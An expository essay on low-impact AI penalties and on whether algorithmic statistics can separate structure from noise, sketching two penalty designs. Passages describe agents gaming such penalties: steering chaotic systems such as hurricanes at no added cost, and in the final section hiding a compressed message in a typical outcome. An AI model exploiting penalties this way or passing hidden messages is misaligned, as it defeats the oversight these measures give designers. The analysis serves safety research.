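# Separating structure from incidental detail as a basis for AI impact measures

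## Why does an AI impact measure need to ignore detail?

In AI safety, an impact measure is a number for how much an AI agent's actions change the world. Designers usually subtract it from the agent's reward so that the agent does its task without changing much else. But every action also changes countless things that nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. A measure that counts all of them can't be used to distinguish a careful plan from a reckless one, so it needs some way to ignore detail. One candidate comes from algorithmic statistics, a branch of information theory that splits the description of any object into structure and noise. An impact measure might count only the changes to structure.

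### The penalty and the baseline

Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. A very capable agent might do this with self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is pink, which the instruction doesn't forbid. The designers could add clauses against this and other dangers they thought of, but the list would have to cover everything people value, and it would miss whatever the agent learned to do later. The low-impact approach instead penalises change in general.

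Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's utility as

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters. They put an upper bound on u and none on R, so that no gain on the task can pay for an unlimited impact. Suppose, as an illustration, that u is the share of cars painted. Ordinary paint reaches 98% of them with R = 0.1, and nanomachines reach all of them with R = 50. With μ = 1 the ordinary plan scores 0.88 and the nanomachines score −49. Everything rests on R telling the two plans apart.

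R is a distance from a baseline, the course of events used for comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To make this precise, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire with a tiny chance of interruption. X is the event that the signal arrives, ¬X the event that it does not, and the agent compares the future it expects given X with the future it expects given ¬X. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, describe problems with other baselines. If the baseline is the world as it stood when the agent started, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it is the world in which the agent stops acting from now on, the baseline for a self-driving car halfway round a bend is a crash. Even so, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the typical method as a penalty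 on deviations from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

### Why the complete state of the world will not do

The crudest distance counts the things the agent affects. In *AI Alignment*, a set of lecture slides, Yudkowsky (2016) applies this measure to a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The robot gets 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, minus a penalty based on the number of nodes in its causal model that its actions affect. This works while the model is simple, with a few arrows running from arm to bucket to water. But a better model includes gravity, under which every mass pulls on every other, so any movement of the robot affects every particle. Every action then gets the same penalty, which doesn't change which action scores highest, so the robot chooses as if it had no penalty.

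Raising μ does not help, because it lowers every score by the same amount. If the designers exempt a special "do nothing" action, a large μ just makes the robot do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that as designers lower a parameter like μ, the AI may go straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously, with no useful setting in between.

Gravity between a robot and distant air matters at the level of molecules. A course note on chaos by Hammett cites a textbook exercise in which the pull of a single electron at the edge of the universe makes the paths of air molecules completely different after about 60 collisions. This happens because each collision amplifies the error. A molecule that arrives off course by a small distance d strikes its neighbour, of radius r, at an angle that is off by roughly d/r. By the next collision, a distance λ further on, it is off course by about d ×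 λ/r. In air, λ is hundreds of times r, so the error grows by a factor of hundreds each time, and even a minuscule push moves a molecule off course by more than its own width in well under a microsecond.

As Yudkowsky notes in the Arbital article, this failure might also appear only after training, since an agent could behave well while its causal model is small and lose its restraint once it has learned more physics.

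A better measure would ask how far the agent moves things. The second attempt in Yudkowsky's slides adds up distances over all particles:

Impact(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖

Here xᵢ(a) is the position of particle i after action a, and xᵢ(∅) is its position after the null action. A twitch of the thumb now adds almost nothing to the penalty for particles on the far side of the galaxy. The problem returns in chaotic systems, where small differences grow until two histories are about as far apart as any two histories of that system can be. Weather is the standard example. Since Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, meteorologists have put the limit of reliable forecasts at about two weeks, because tiny errors in the starting conditions grow so fast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) contests that figure, reporting skilful retrospective forecasts out to at least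 33 days. The exact limit matters little for an impact measure, because the air over the Atlantic will eventually be far from where it would have been had the robot stayed still, whichever paint the robot used. The atmosphere therefore contributes its maximum penalty to every plan.

Worse, once the penalty reaches its maximum, the agent can steer the outcome without increasing it. If the air molecules are going to end up somewhere else anyway, choosing where adds no penalty. A hurricane aimed at a city gets about the same penalty as one that nobody aimed. This kind of steering works in small models. Lorenz's best-known system has three equations, and its state moves unpredictably between the two wings of a butterfly-shaped figure. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) presents a controller that keeps the state in one wing with small nudges. Planning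 further ahead allowed smaller nudges, because the system amplifies early ones. Real weather is much harder to control. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) argues that chaos could make control of storms very efficient, but reports no known published work that had applied these methods to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. Aimed hurricanes are therefore a concern about agents much more capable than the weather controllers of 2025.

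How soon the penalty reaches its ceiling also depends on the model the agent uses to compute it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four leading machine-learning weather models reproduce the rapid early growth of small differences poorly, even though their forecasts are skilful. An agent with a similar world model would predict that the effects of its actions spread more slowly than they do. Its penalty would therefore differ between plans for longer, but a more accurate model would remove this benefit. Designers could deliberately keep the model weak, but the agent would then be less useful.

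### Foreseeable effects

Armstrong and Levinstein deal with chaos by comparing probabilities. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. The effect is large, but they think it should not count as high impact, because any small thing could have swung such a close election. If the AI's estimate of Alice's chances was the same with or without the apricots, the penalty is zero. This works for many chaotic effects, since in most chaotic systems the agent's contribution is lost among a vast number of other influences it doesn't know about.

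The drawback is that impact now depends on what the agent can foresee. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable to release poison into the environment so long as the agent did not know who would be hurt. An agent that can work out which sneeze leads to which hurricane will find that some trivial acts have a huge predicted impact. If the designers exempt such effects as a class, the agent can use them to do what it likes.

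An impact measure that compares probabilities also needs a coarser description of the world. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it, so any fully specified world has probability zero given X or probability zero given ¬X. The two distributions therefore do not overlap, however little the AI does. This makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, infinite. Somebody has to group the worlds before the agent can make the comparison.

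### Who chooses the grouping?

Coarse-graining means sorting detailed states into classes and treating all the members of a class as the same. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, suggested doing it with a huge list of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Worlds with very similar results go into one class. The later paper with Levinstein asks for millions or billions of such variables, among them the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. With V standing for a full set of values, one version of the penalty is

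R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all possible sets of values. Nobody has to care about circus tickets for this to work. The variables are tripwires. An agent that took over the world would find it hard to leave billions of unrelated quantities as they were, and each further variable makes it harder.

From the start, Armstrong worried that the agent might tamper with the measurements, and that the classes might merge worlds that people would find very different or separate worlds that people consider virtually identical. If no variable on the list depends on whether a particular village exists, the penalty does not distinguish a world with the village from one without it.

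In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky predicted that a coarse-grained measure would lead the AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back onto its coarse-grained path. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1, a penalty for massive nanotechnology that is reliably at least 1 rules it out. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a coarse-graining that counts massive nanotechnology as a large change and some useful plan as a small one, and nobody has found one that does.

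An impact measure can't use size alone to decide which details to ignore, for example by tracking macroscopic objects such as animals, mountains and planets but not atoms. Naiff and Goel give a counterexample in which an AI finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial in comparison. They conclude that a designer has to specify what is relevant to humans.

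That conclusion is one side of a dilemma in Yudkowsky's Arbital article. Which variables matter depends on human values, and the answer is fragile and can't be reduced to a short formula. Yet low impact was attractive because it seemed simpler than human values. "Have fewer side effects" looked like an idea with a simple core, which an agent might learn from a manageable amount of training. If the measure needs the full list of what matters, that simplicity is lost. In the pink car example, people will notice that their cars are pink, and a sensible measure should allow that. But if nanomachines in the paint go on to replicate, that is also a consequence of the finished paint job. The plainest difference is that people mind the replication and don't mind noticing the color. Yudkowsky leaves room for a more abstract distinction, which is that perhaps most ways of painting a car lead to people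 noticing and only a few lead to runaway replication. But "typical consequences" is a poor standard for an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant, because it should err on the side of preventing a leak.

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that an impact measure can't work in the real world unless it represents the world in nearly the terms people use to judge outcomes. Any computer that does something important gives off heat, which alters the weather, and it changes when people do things, so they meet different people and have different children. Getting such a representation may take as much human input as learning human values would, and a designer who had those values could do without the impact measure.

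This is a strong suspicion rather than a proof, and it implies less than it may seem to. An impact measure can depend on human values and still be useful, but it must be easier to specify than all of those values together. Teaching an AI how different two worlds are may be easier than teaching it which one is better. The example of the children also counts partly against the suspicion, because a human description of the world would certainly register that different people exist. People ignore such effects because they can't foresee them, so a human-like representation would not by itself remove the butterfly effect.

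Later measures mostly compare what the agent can do rather than the states themselves. Relative reachability penalises the agent for losing the ability to reach other states. Attainable utility preservation, which came later, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on it. Someone still has to choose how to describe the states for the first measure and which goals to use for the second.

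There is some reason to hope for a grouping that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Hammett points out that chaos can't make it snow in New York in July. It can determine whether rain falls on the 28th or the 30th, but the statistics of the weather stay predictable. Similarly, someone who wants to know what happens when two gases mix tracks the average pressure and ignores the individual molecules, whatever they value. Armstrong's 2012 post proposed using information theory to measure how much extra information it takes to describe the future with the AI, given a description of the future without it. The post also noted a problem with this approach, since the shortest description of the AI's future might be just the AI's source code and the fact that somebody switched it on. Algorithmic statistics also measures descriptions by their length, but it separates the part that states an object's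 regularities from the part that fills in the rest. If that separation could provide the grouping, a penalty could ignore the air molecules and still count the nanomachines. Can a formal theory choose the grouping this way, without any information about what people value?

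## How does algorithmic statistics split an object into structure and noise?

Algorithmic statistics treats an object as a string of zeros and ones, which might encode a photograph, a table of measurements or the positions of all the molecules in a room. It describes the string using a model that gives the regularities and an index that fills in the rest. Most strings allow many such divisions. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi give the example of a painting, where the relevant information could be the image, the brush strokes or something finer, depending on what interests the viewer. They wanted a mathematical condition that forces a sensible division, and the one they use depends only on the lengths of computer programs.

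### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random. A string generated by tossing a fair coin almost always has a complexity close to its own length, because most strings have no much shorter program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one string in a thousand.

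The value of K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A fixed-length translator lets a program in one language run in another, so switching languages changes a string's complexity by at most the translator's length. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) stress in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the exact complexity of a single short string therefore means little. Equations in this field hold up to a constant, written O(1), or up to a small term that grows like log n. No program can compute K for every string, and the same difficulty applies to splitting a string into structure and noise.

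A program that can read another string y may need fewer bits to produce x, and the conditional complexity K(x|y) is the smallest number of bits that will do. If x is a random string of n bits and y is three times x, each has a complexity of about n. But K(y|x) is only a few bits, because the program only needs to multiply by three.

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) describes K(x) as entangling contributions from structure and from irreducible randomness, so K(x) alone does not measure structure. Coin tosses have the highest complexity but no structure, and an impact measure that used K alone would still mostly measure the random details of air molecules. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi illustrates how he wants to separate structure from randomness with a series of astronomical observations. The shortest description of the series would contain the laws of gravity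 and the settings of the observation, followed by a list of measurement errors. Both parts take up bits, but only the laws and settings are meaningful.

### Models and two-part codes

A model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that contains x. Its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of S and then halts. The set of all n-bit strings is a very simple model. The set of n-bit strings with a zero in every odd position is only slightly more complex.

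The program that lists a model's members has to halt, because otherwise the theory would fail. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) considers allowing programs that keep producing members without ever declaring the list complete. A very short program of this kind can produce all the strings of complexity at most k. That set would then be a simple, well-fitting model of every string of complexity k, whatever regularities the string had.

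Once the model is fixed, the position of x in the list singles it out. Writing that position takes log|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members and the logarithm is to base 2. The model and the index together make a two-part code. Since this is one way of producing x, it can't be shorter than the shortest way:

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log|S| + O(1)

The K(S) bits that specify the set S are the candidate for structure, and the log|S| bits that index x within S are the candidate for noise. At one extreme, the set of all n-bit strings takes very few bits to specify but needs an n-bit index. At the other, the set {x} needs no index but takes K(x) bits to specify.

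To say how well a model fits, the theory uses the randomness deficiency of x in S:

δ(x|S) = log|S| − K(x|S)

The randomness deficiency of x in S is the number of bits that someone who already has S could save by using the shortest description of x instead of its index in S. If it is near zero, x is a typical member of S. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) notes that at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of members have a deficiency above c, so most members are typical. A member of the odd-zeros set would be untypical if its even positions held twice as many ones as zeros, because most members have about the same number of each in those positions.

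Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that a typical member of a set has every simple property that nearly all members have. They use this to explain how to send a picture of rain through a narrow channel. The sender transmits only the model, which is a set of pictures, and the receiver picks a member at random. The drops are in different places, but the new picture serves as well as the original. An impact measure similarly needs to ignore the exact position of each air molecule.

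Typicality alone does not pick out a good model. Every x is typical in {x}, and also in {x, y}, where y can be any unrelated string. A stricter condition rules out the second set. S is a sufficient statistic of x if

K(S) + log|S| = K(x) + O(1)

so that the two-part code wastes almost nothing. The set {x, y} usually fails, because its program has to spend bits on y. A sufficient statistic also fits well automatically. If x had a much shorter description given S than its index, someone could use that description in place of the index and end up with a program for x shorter than the shortest one.

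The set {x} is still a sufficient statistic, since it takes K(x) bits to describe and x needs no index within it. The final condition is therefore that K(S) be as small as possible. The sufficient statistic that meets this condition is called the minimal sufficient statistic, and it is the theory's proposal for the structure of x. The K(S) bits that describe the set are structure, and the log|S| bits of the index that picks out x are noise.

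The term "sufficient statistic" comes from R. A. Fisher, who in 1922 called a summary of data sufficient if it keeps all the relevant information. For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. What counts as noise can depend on the rest of the data. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) gives the example of a fact's exact phrasing, which is usually noise but becomes part of the sufficient statistic if people quote the fact so widely that the same words keep recurring.

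### The structure function

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed this scheme near the end of his career, in a talk in Tallinn and a short abstract of 1974. (Gács and his co-authors date the talk to 1973, Vereshchagin and Shen to 1974.) The abstract is his only written record of the proposal. The information theorist Thomas Cover recalled spending many hours trying to understand the motivation for it. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi worked out the theory of sufficient statistics around 2000, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi then analysed the function central to Kolmogorov's proposal.

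This structure function gives the shortest possible index for each limit a on the complexity of the model:

h_x(a) = min { log|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ a }

Two companion functions use the same limit. One gives the length of the shortest two-part code:

λ_x(a) = min { K(S) + log|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ a }

The other gives the best fit, meaning the smallest randomness deficiency:

β_x(a) = min { δ(x|S) : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ a }

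On a graph of h_x, the horizontal axis shows the bits available for the model and the vertical axis shows the bits left for the index. At the far left, h_x is infinite because no program that short can list a set containing x. About log n bits are enough to specify the string's length, n, and from there on h_x is at most n. The curve then falls by at least one bit for each further bit of model, up to logarithmic terms, because we can cut a model's list in half and use one more bit to specify which half contains x.

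The curve cannot fall below the line a + h = K(x), since the two-part code would then be shorter than the shortest program. The point where the curve first meets this line gives the minimal sufficient statistic. To the left of that point, even the best models miss some of the regularity in x. To the right, the curve stays within a logarithmic term of the line. Each extra bit in the model saves only one bit in the index, so the extra bits only record noise. This is overfitting, and it ends at a = K(x) with the model {x}.

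Kolmogorov's abstract uses the graph to distinguish two senses of "random". A string with no short description is random in a negative sense. It is random in a positive, probabilistic sense only if the curve also meets the line at a small value of a, meaning that a simple model accounts for the string.

### Three strings

For a typical string x of n coin tosses, K(x) is about n. The set of all n-bit strings takes about log n bits to describe, and identifying x within it takes another n bits, so the curve meets the line almost at once. For a million tosses, the structure is about 20 bits, which state the length, and everything else is noise. This model hardly shortens the description, but *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) defends it on the grounds that it can at least be refuted, since we would have to abandon it if anyone found a short description of the tosses.

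For a string of n random bits followed by n zeros, the complexity is still about n, but the set of all strings of length 2n needs an index of 2n bits, which is n more than necessary. A better model is the set of strings of that length whose second half is all zeros. Describing this set takes only O(log n) bits and the index takes n bits, so the model is sufficient. The string has barely more structure than the coin tosses, even though half of it is perfectly regular, because the theory measures structure by the number of bits needed to state a regularity, regardless of how much of the string the regularity covers.

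The third string has 1,000 bits, of which 100 are ones in no particular order. The natural model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat the general case of a string with k ones. If the length is already known, specifying the set requires only the number of ones, which is between 0 and 1,000 and so takes log 1001, or about 10 bits. The set has 1000!/(100! × 900!) members, so the string's index in the set takes about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, which is also the complexity of the string if nothing else about it is regular. The table compares this model with others, leaving out the fixed constants.

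| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 526 |
| Strings with at most 127 ones | 3 | 545 | 548 | 74 |
| Strings with exactly 100 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 | 0 |
| Exactly 100 ones, with the first 200 bits of the index fixed | 210 | 264 | 474 | 0 |
| The string itself | 474 | 0 | 474 | 0 |

Describing the set of strings with at most 127 ones takes three bits, which are the three leading bits of the number of ones in binary. They shorten the index by 455 bits. The next seven bits give the exact number of ones and shorten the index by another 81 bits. Each bit after that shortens it by only one bit, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the set of strings with exactly 100 ones.

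A string of 100 ones followed by 900 zeros belongs to the same set but has different structure. The set is a poor model of this string because a short program can print it, which makes almost all of the 464-bit index unnecessary.

Ten bits is about log 1000, the size of the error terms in many of the theory's results. The separation is clearer for longer strings. A string of a million bits with 100,000 ones needs about 20 bits for the model and about 469,000 for the index, so making the string a thousand times longer doubles the structure and multiplies the noise by a thousand.

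### Short codes fit well

In the table, the deficiency always equals the total minus 474, but this isn't true of every model. In general, the bits that a two-part code wastes have two sources:

K(S) + log|S| − K(x) ≈ δ(x|S) + K(S|x)

K(S|x) is the number of bits in the model that do not come from x. Vereshchagin and Shen show how large it can be by taking the set of all n-bit strings and removing one random string y that is unrelated to x. A typical x stays typical, so the deficiency remains near zero. But the model's program now has to specify y, so it is about n bits long.

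The central theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi is that the best models avoid this kind of waste. Up to logarithmic terms,

β_x(a) = λ_x(a) − K(x) = h_x(a) + a − K(x)

A model that gives the shortest two-part code within a limit also fits x about as well as any model within that limit. But a model can fit x that well without giving the shortest code, and the set with y removed is an example.

Vereshchagin and Shen prove, by counting models, that whenever a model of x contains k bits that have nothing to do with x, a better model exists without them. If a model S fits x well but K(S|x) is a large number k, then x must have about 2ᵏ models as simple and as small as S. Otherwise, a program given x could list them all and pick out S with fewer than k bits. They show that a string with so many models must also have one that is no larger than S and about k bits simpler.

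This matters in practice because nobody can compute the randomness deficiency of a string in a given model. A program can find better and better lower bounds on it, which may expose a bad model, but no general method produces the converging upper bounds needed to confirm a good one. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine scientists with competing explanations of the same data. The inventor of a model cannot convince the others that its deficiency is negligible, but everyone can add the length of the program to the length of the index and compare totals. The statistician Jorma Rissanen, who did not know of Kolmogorov's proposal, based a practical method called the minimum description length principle on the same sum.

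The code length must include the full index of x in the model S. Suppose it included only K(x|S), the length of the shortest program that produces x given S. For a string of n zeros, the set of all n-bit strings would then score as well as {x}, because a short program prints n zeros given either model. The method would not favor "always zero" over "a fair coin". With the full index, the code is n bits longer under the fair-coin model.

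The theorem also brings together two definitions of sophistication, which is the usual name for the amount of structure in a string. Moshe Koppel introduced the term in the 1980s and described it as the minimal amount of planning that must have gone into the string. His version used programs that halt on every input instead of finite sets, and it required a nearly shortest two-part code. A later version, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) credits to Mota and colleagues, asks only for a good fit. Sophistication is then the smallest K(S) among the sets in which x is typical, up to a stated tolerance c:

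soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S, δ(x|S) ≤ c }

By the theorem, the two requirements lead to the same value, up to logarithmic changes in the value and the tolerance.

An object's sophistication can depend heavily on the tolerance. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes an n-bit string x for which the set of all n-bit strings wastes a small number of bits, δ, and the only fully sufficient model is {x}. If the tolerance is below δ, the sophistication is K(x), which is nearly n. If it is above δ, the simple set qualifies and the sophistication drops to almost nothing. An impact measure that used sophistication would need to fix the tolerance in advance, and that choice would determine whether some strings counted as all structure or all noise.

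### Every curve belongs to some string

A structure function starts no higher than n, falls by at least one bit for each extra bit allowed for the model, and reaches zero at a = K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that every curve within these limits is the structure function of some string, up to an error that is logarithmic in the string's length plus a term for the complexity of the curve.

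The construction starts from the desired curve and, for each limit a, lists every set of complexity at most a that is small enough to put its members' structure functions below the curve. There are at most about 2ᵃ such sets, and if the curve has height t at a, each has at most 2ᵗ members. Together they cover at most about 2ᵃ⁺ᵗ strings, and a + t never exceeds n. With the sizes set slightly lower, the sets for all limits together still cover fewer than the 2ⁿ strings of length n. So some string is in none of them, and the first such string has a structure function that nowhere falls below the curve. A further argument shows that this function also stays close to the curve.

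Two strings of the same length and complexity can therefore divide very differently into structure and noise. In the extreme case, the curve stays above the line until a is close to K(x), so the string has no sufficient model much simpler than itself, and all of its information counts as structure. *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) notes that some sufficient models encode the number of strings of bounded complexity rather than anything particular to x, so it is less clear what that information is about.

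Such strings may never occur in practice. Vereshchagin and Shen report that if a program uses random bits, the probability that it outputs an n-bit string with no good model is at most about 2⁻ᵅ times a factor polynomial in n, where a good model takes at most α bits to describe and fits the string to within α bits. Leonid Levin, who studied the structure function with Kolmogorov in the 1970s, found that the curve reaches the line once a exceeds the information that x contains about which programs halt. He never published the result because he did not believe that strings with much of this information could exist in the world. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) also argues that algorithmic statistics "does not study strings in the physical world". If that is right, the elaborate curves are only of mathematical interest, and physical objects have very little structure in this sense.

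### One object and no assumed distribution

Classical statistics evaluates a method by how it performs, on average or with high probability, over the data that some distribution might produce. Algorithmic statistics instead relates one string to one model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain why this can matter with an example in which 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up zero. This outcome is exactly as probable as any other sequence of tosses. A method that identifies the fair coin as the source is correct, but it misses everything notable about the data. The omission shows up in the string's randomness deficiency, which is close to 100,000 bits in the set of all strings of that length.

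They also point out that for data such as complex video, the sequences that could really occur may have almost no total probability. A method guaranteed to succeed "with high probability" could then fail on every video anyone ever records. The algorithmic results, by contrast, hold for each individual string.

Distributions can still serve as models, with −log P(x) replacing log|S|, and the theorems stay the same up to logarithmic terms. P only describes regularities in x, so we don't have to assume that x was drawn from it. This suits an impact measure, because the history of the world happens only once. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty required the agent's probabilities for the two futures it compared, whereas the split applies to any single state that can be written as a string.

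Someone still has to choose how to encode the state, but most choices make little difference. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that if a computable rule f maps the set of all strings one-to-one onto itself, replacing x with f(x) shifts the structure function by at most about K(f). Listing the same measurements in reverse order therefore changes almost nothing. Replacing each string with its shortest program does not qualify, because the rule must be able to produce every string and most strings are not shortest programs. This replacement erases the distinction between structure and noise. A shortest program is incompressible, so its structure function looks like that of coin tosses, however much structure the original string had.

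## How would an impact measure use the split?

No published impact measure appears to use the structure function or the minimal sufficient statistic, though Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has suggested using the structure function. The closest existing proposals ignore detail in other ways. Besides their long list of variables, Armstrong and Levinstein propose treating an action as low impact if nobody could detect it later. Their example is a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. If we can't tell today whether this person existed, they probably had very little effect on the world. For an AI, Armstrong and Levinstein would measure how much randomly sampled data from, say, 50 years later an ideal reasoner would need to tell, at odds of about ten to one, whether the AI had ever been on. An AI that had remade the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough.

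Two newer papers also come close to using the split in an impact measure. The penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* accepts any scoring function, in principle including one based on structure. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses two-part codes, but to interpret an intelligence score.

The published definitions are enough to sketch two illustrative measures. Let b be a string describing the baseline, y a string describing the outcome of the agent's plan, and S the minimal sufficient statistic of b. Version A also computes the minimal sufficient statistic of y and counts the bits needed to turn each statistic into the other. Version B uses only S and depends on how typical y is as a member of S. Either can serve as R in U = u − μR. An agent unsure of the outcome averages R over the outcomes it predicts.

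### Version A: the distance between two structures

Let T be the minimal sufficient statistic of y. The simplest penalty would be K(T|S), the length of the shortest program that produces the new structure from the old one. But this penalty ignores the information needed to recover the old structure from the new one. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives the example of the empty string, which a short program can produce from any input, although a long random string is intuitively not close to it. This flaw would be dangerous in an impact measure. An agent that ground the whole world into uniform dust would receive a penalty close to zero, because the resulting structure takes very few bits to describe.

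Adding K(S|T), the bits needed to get the old structure back, removes the flaw but can count the same information twice. Take two unrelated random strings of n bits. Each needs n bits to produce from the other, so the sum is 2n. Yet a single list of the positions where they differ, also n bits long, turns either one into the other. *Information Distance* (2010) therefore uses the larger of the two quantities, and version A can do the same:

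R_A = max { K(T|S), K(S|T) }

Up to a logarithmic term, this is the length of the shortest program that converts S into T and T into S.

In the 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, let each position stand for a household and each one mean that the household has no electricity. S is the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. Suppose the agent's actions shuffle the string at random, so that a different set of 100 households has no power. The new string almost always has the same minimal sufficient statistic, so R_A is zero.

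Now suppose the agent's plan leaves 200 households without power. T is the set of strings with exactly 200 ones, so the structure has changed. But a program can turn S into T just by doubling the number of ones, and another can turn T into S by halving it. Each program takes a few bits, which is within the theory's error terms and so hardly distinguishable from zero. In a city of a million households, doubling the outages from 100,000 to 200,000 takes the same few bits.

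A smaller change can incur a larger penalty. As *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out, the number of ones takes the full log n bits only if it has no shorter description. Describing a change from 100 outages to 137 may take up to 10 bits, because 137 has no especially simple relation to 100. An agent with this penalty would therefore have a slight reason to cut off 200 households, which is double 100, rather than 137.

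The number of bits in a structural change is a poor guide to its size, and even worse to its importance, because it measures how much someone would have to be told to update their model. "Everybody is dead" is a short message, so Version A would not give a large penalty for killing everyone. It would give large penalties only to changes that are complicated to describe, such as replacing one intricate set of institutions with another.

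### Version B: is the outcome typical of the baseline?

Version B avoids comparing two models. It takes the regularities of the baseline as given and measures how well the outcome fits them, using the randomness deficiency:

R_B = log|S| − K(y|S) if y is in S, and M otherwise

M is a large fixed penalty. Vereshchagin and Vitányi define the deficiency of a string outside S as infinite, but an infinite penalty would make planning impossible, because every plan has some tiny chance of an outcome outside S and would therefore have an infinite expected penalty. Arbital describes a related mistake, in which an impact penalty was written as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing minuscule probabilities of vast impacts. M should still be larger than log|S|, which is 464 bits here,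 or the agent could reduce its penalty by moving an untypical outcome out of S.

A low R_B is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability, because a typical y passes any simple test that nearly all members of S pass. A random shuffle almost always gives a low R_B, and fewer than one shuffle in a million would give a value above 20 bits.

Suppose instead that the agent moves all the ones to the front, so that the first 100 households are without power and the rest have it. Under version A, the measured impact is only a few bits, because short programs convert between the sorted string and the set S. Under version B, it is almost the full 464 bits, because a short program can pick out the sorted string from S. The same applies when all the air molecules in a room gather in one corner, since the molecules are the same but this arrangement almost never arises by chance.

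Version B handles the edge of the set badly. A string with 101 ones lies outside S and gets the penalty M, just as a string with 1,000 ones does. Chance alone could trigger this penalty. If each household independently has a 10% chance of losing power, the daily number of outages has a standard deviation of about 9.5 and is exactly 100 only about 4% of the time, so an agent that did nothing would usually get the maximum penalty.

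The remedy is to use a probability distribution P as the model. Vereshchagin and Shen then define the deficiency as

δ(y|P) = −log P(y) − K(y|P)

If P describes 1,000 independent tosses that each come up one with probability 0.1, a string with 101 ones is now typical. For a particular string with 200 ones, −log P(y) is about 786 bits, and identifying the string among all those with 200 ones takes about 717 bits. The deficiency is about 69 bits, minus the few needed to state the number 200. So the penalty rises gradually as the outcome departs from what the baseline makes likely.

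The table compares these penalties with the number of positions that change. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, include a measure of this kind, Hamming distance, among their examples of distortion measures. The table's entries leave out the few bits needed to name each change.

| Change to the string | Positions changed | Version A | Version B with the set S | Version B with the distribution P |
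|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | about 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 ones moved to the front | about 180 | a few | 464 | 469 |
| One more one | 1 | a few | M | 0 |
| 100 more ones | 100 | a few | M | 69 |

Counting positions does not solve the problem of size, because the random shuffle then counts as a larger change than 100 new outages. A shuffle leaves about 10 of the original outages in place, so about 90 disappear and 90 appear elsewhere. With the distribution, version B ignores the shuffle and responds to the new outages, but gathering 100 existing outages at one end of the list scores nearly seven times as high as causing 100 new ones. This makes sense as a measure of how surprising each outcome would be under the baseline, but much less sense as a measure of harm, since most people would rather have the outages rearranged than doubled.

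### What can the agent do inside the noise?

The set S in the example leaves 464 bits open, so it has about 2⁴⁶⁴ members. Nearly all of them are typical, and the agent can bring about any typical member without penalty. It could even send a message through its choice of member, since a 464-bit index has room for 58 eight-bit characters. Plain English would be risky because it is compressible, which would give the string at that index a high deficiency. But if the agent compressed the message first, the index would look random and the string would be as typical as any other. A system that knew S could then read the message from the pattern of outages.

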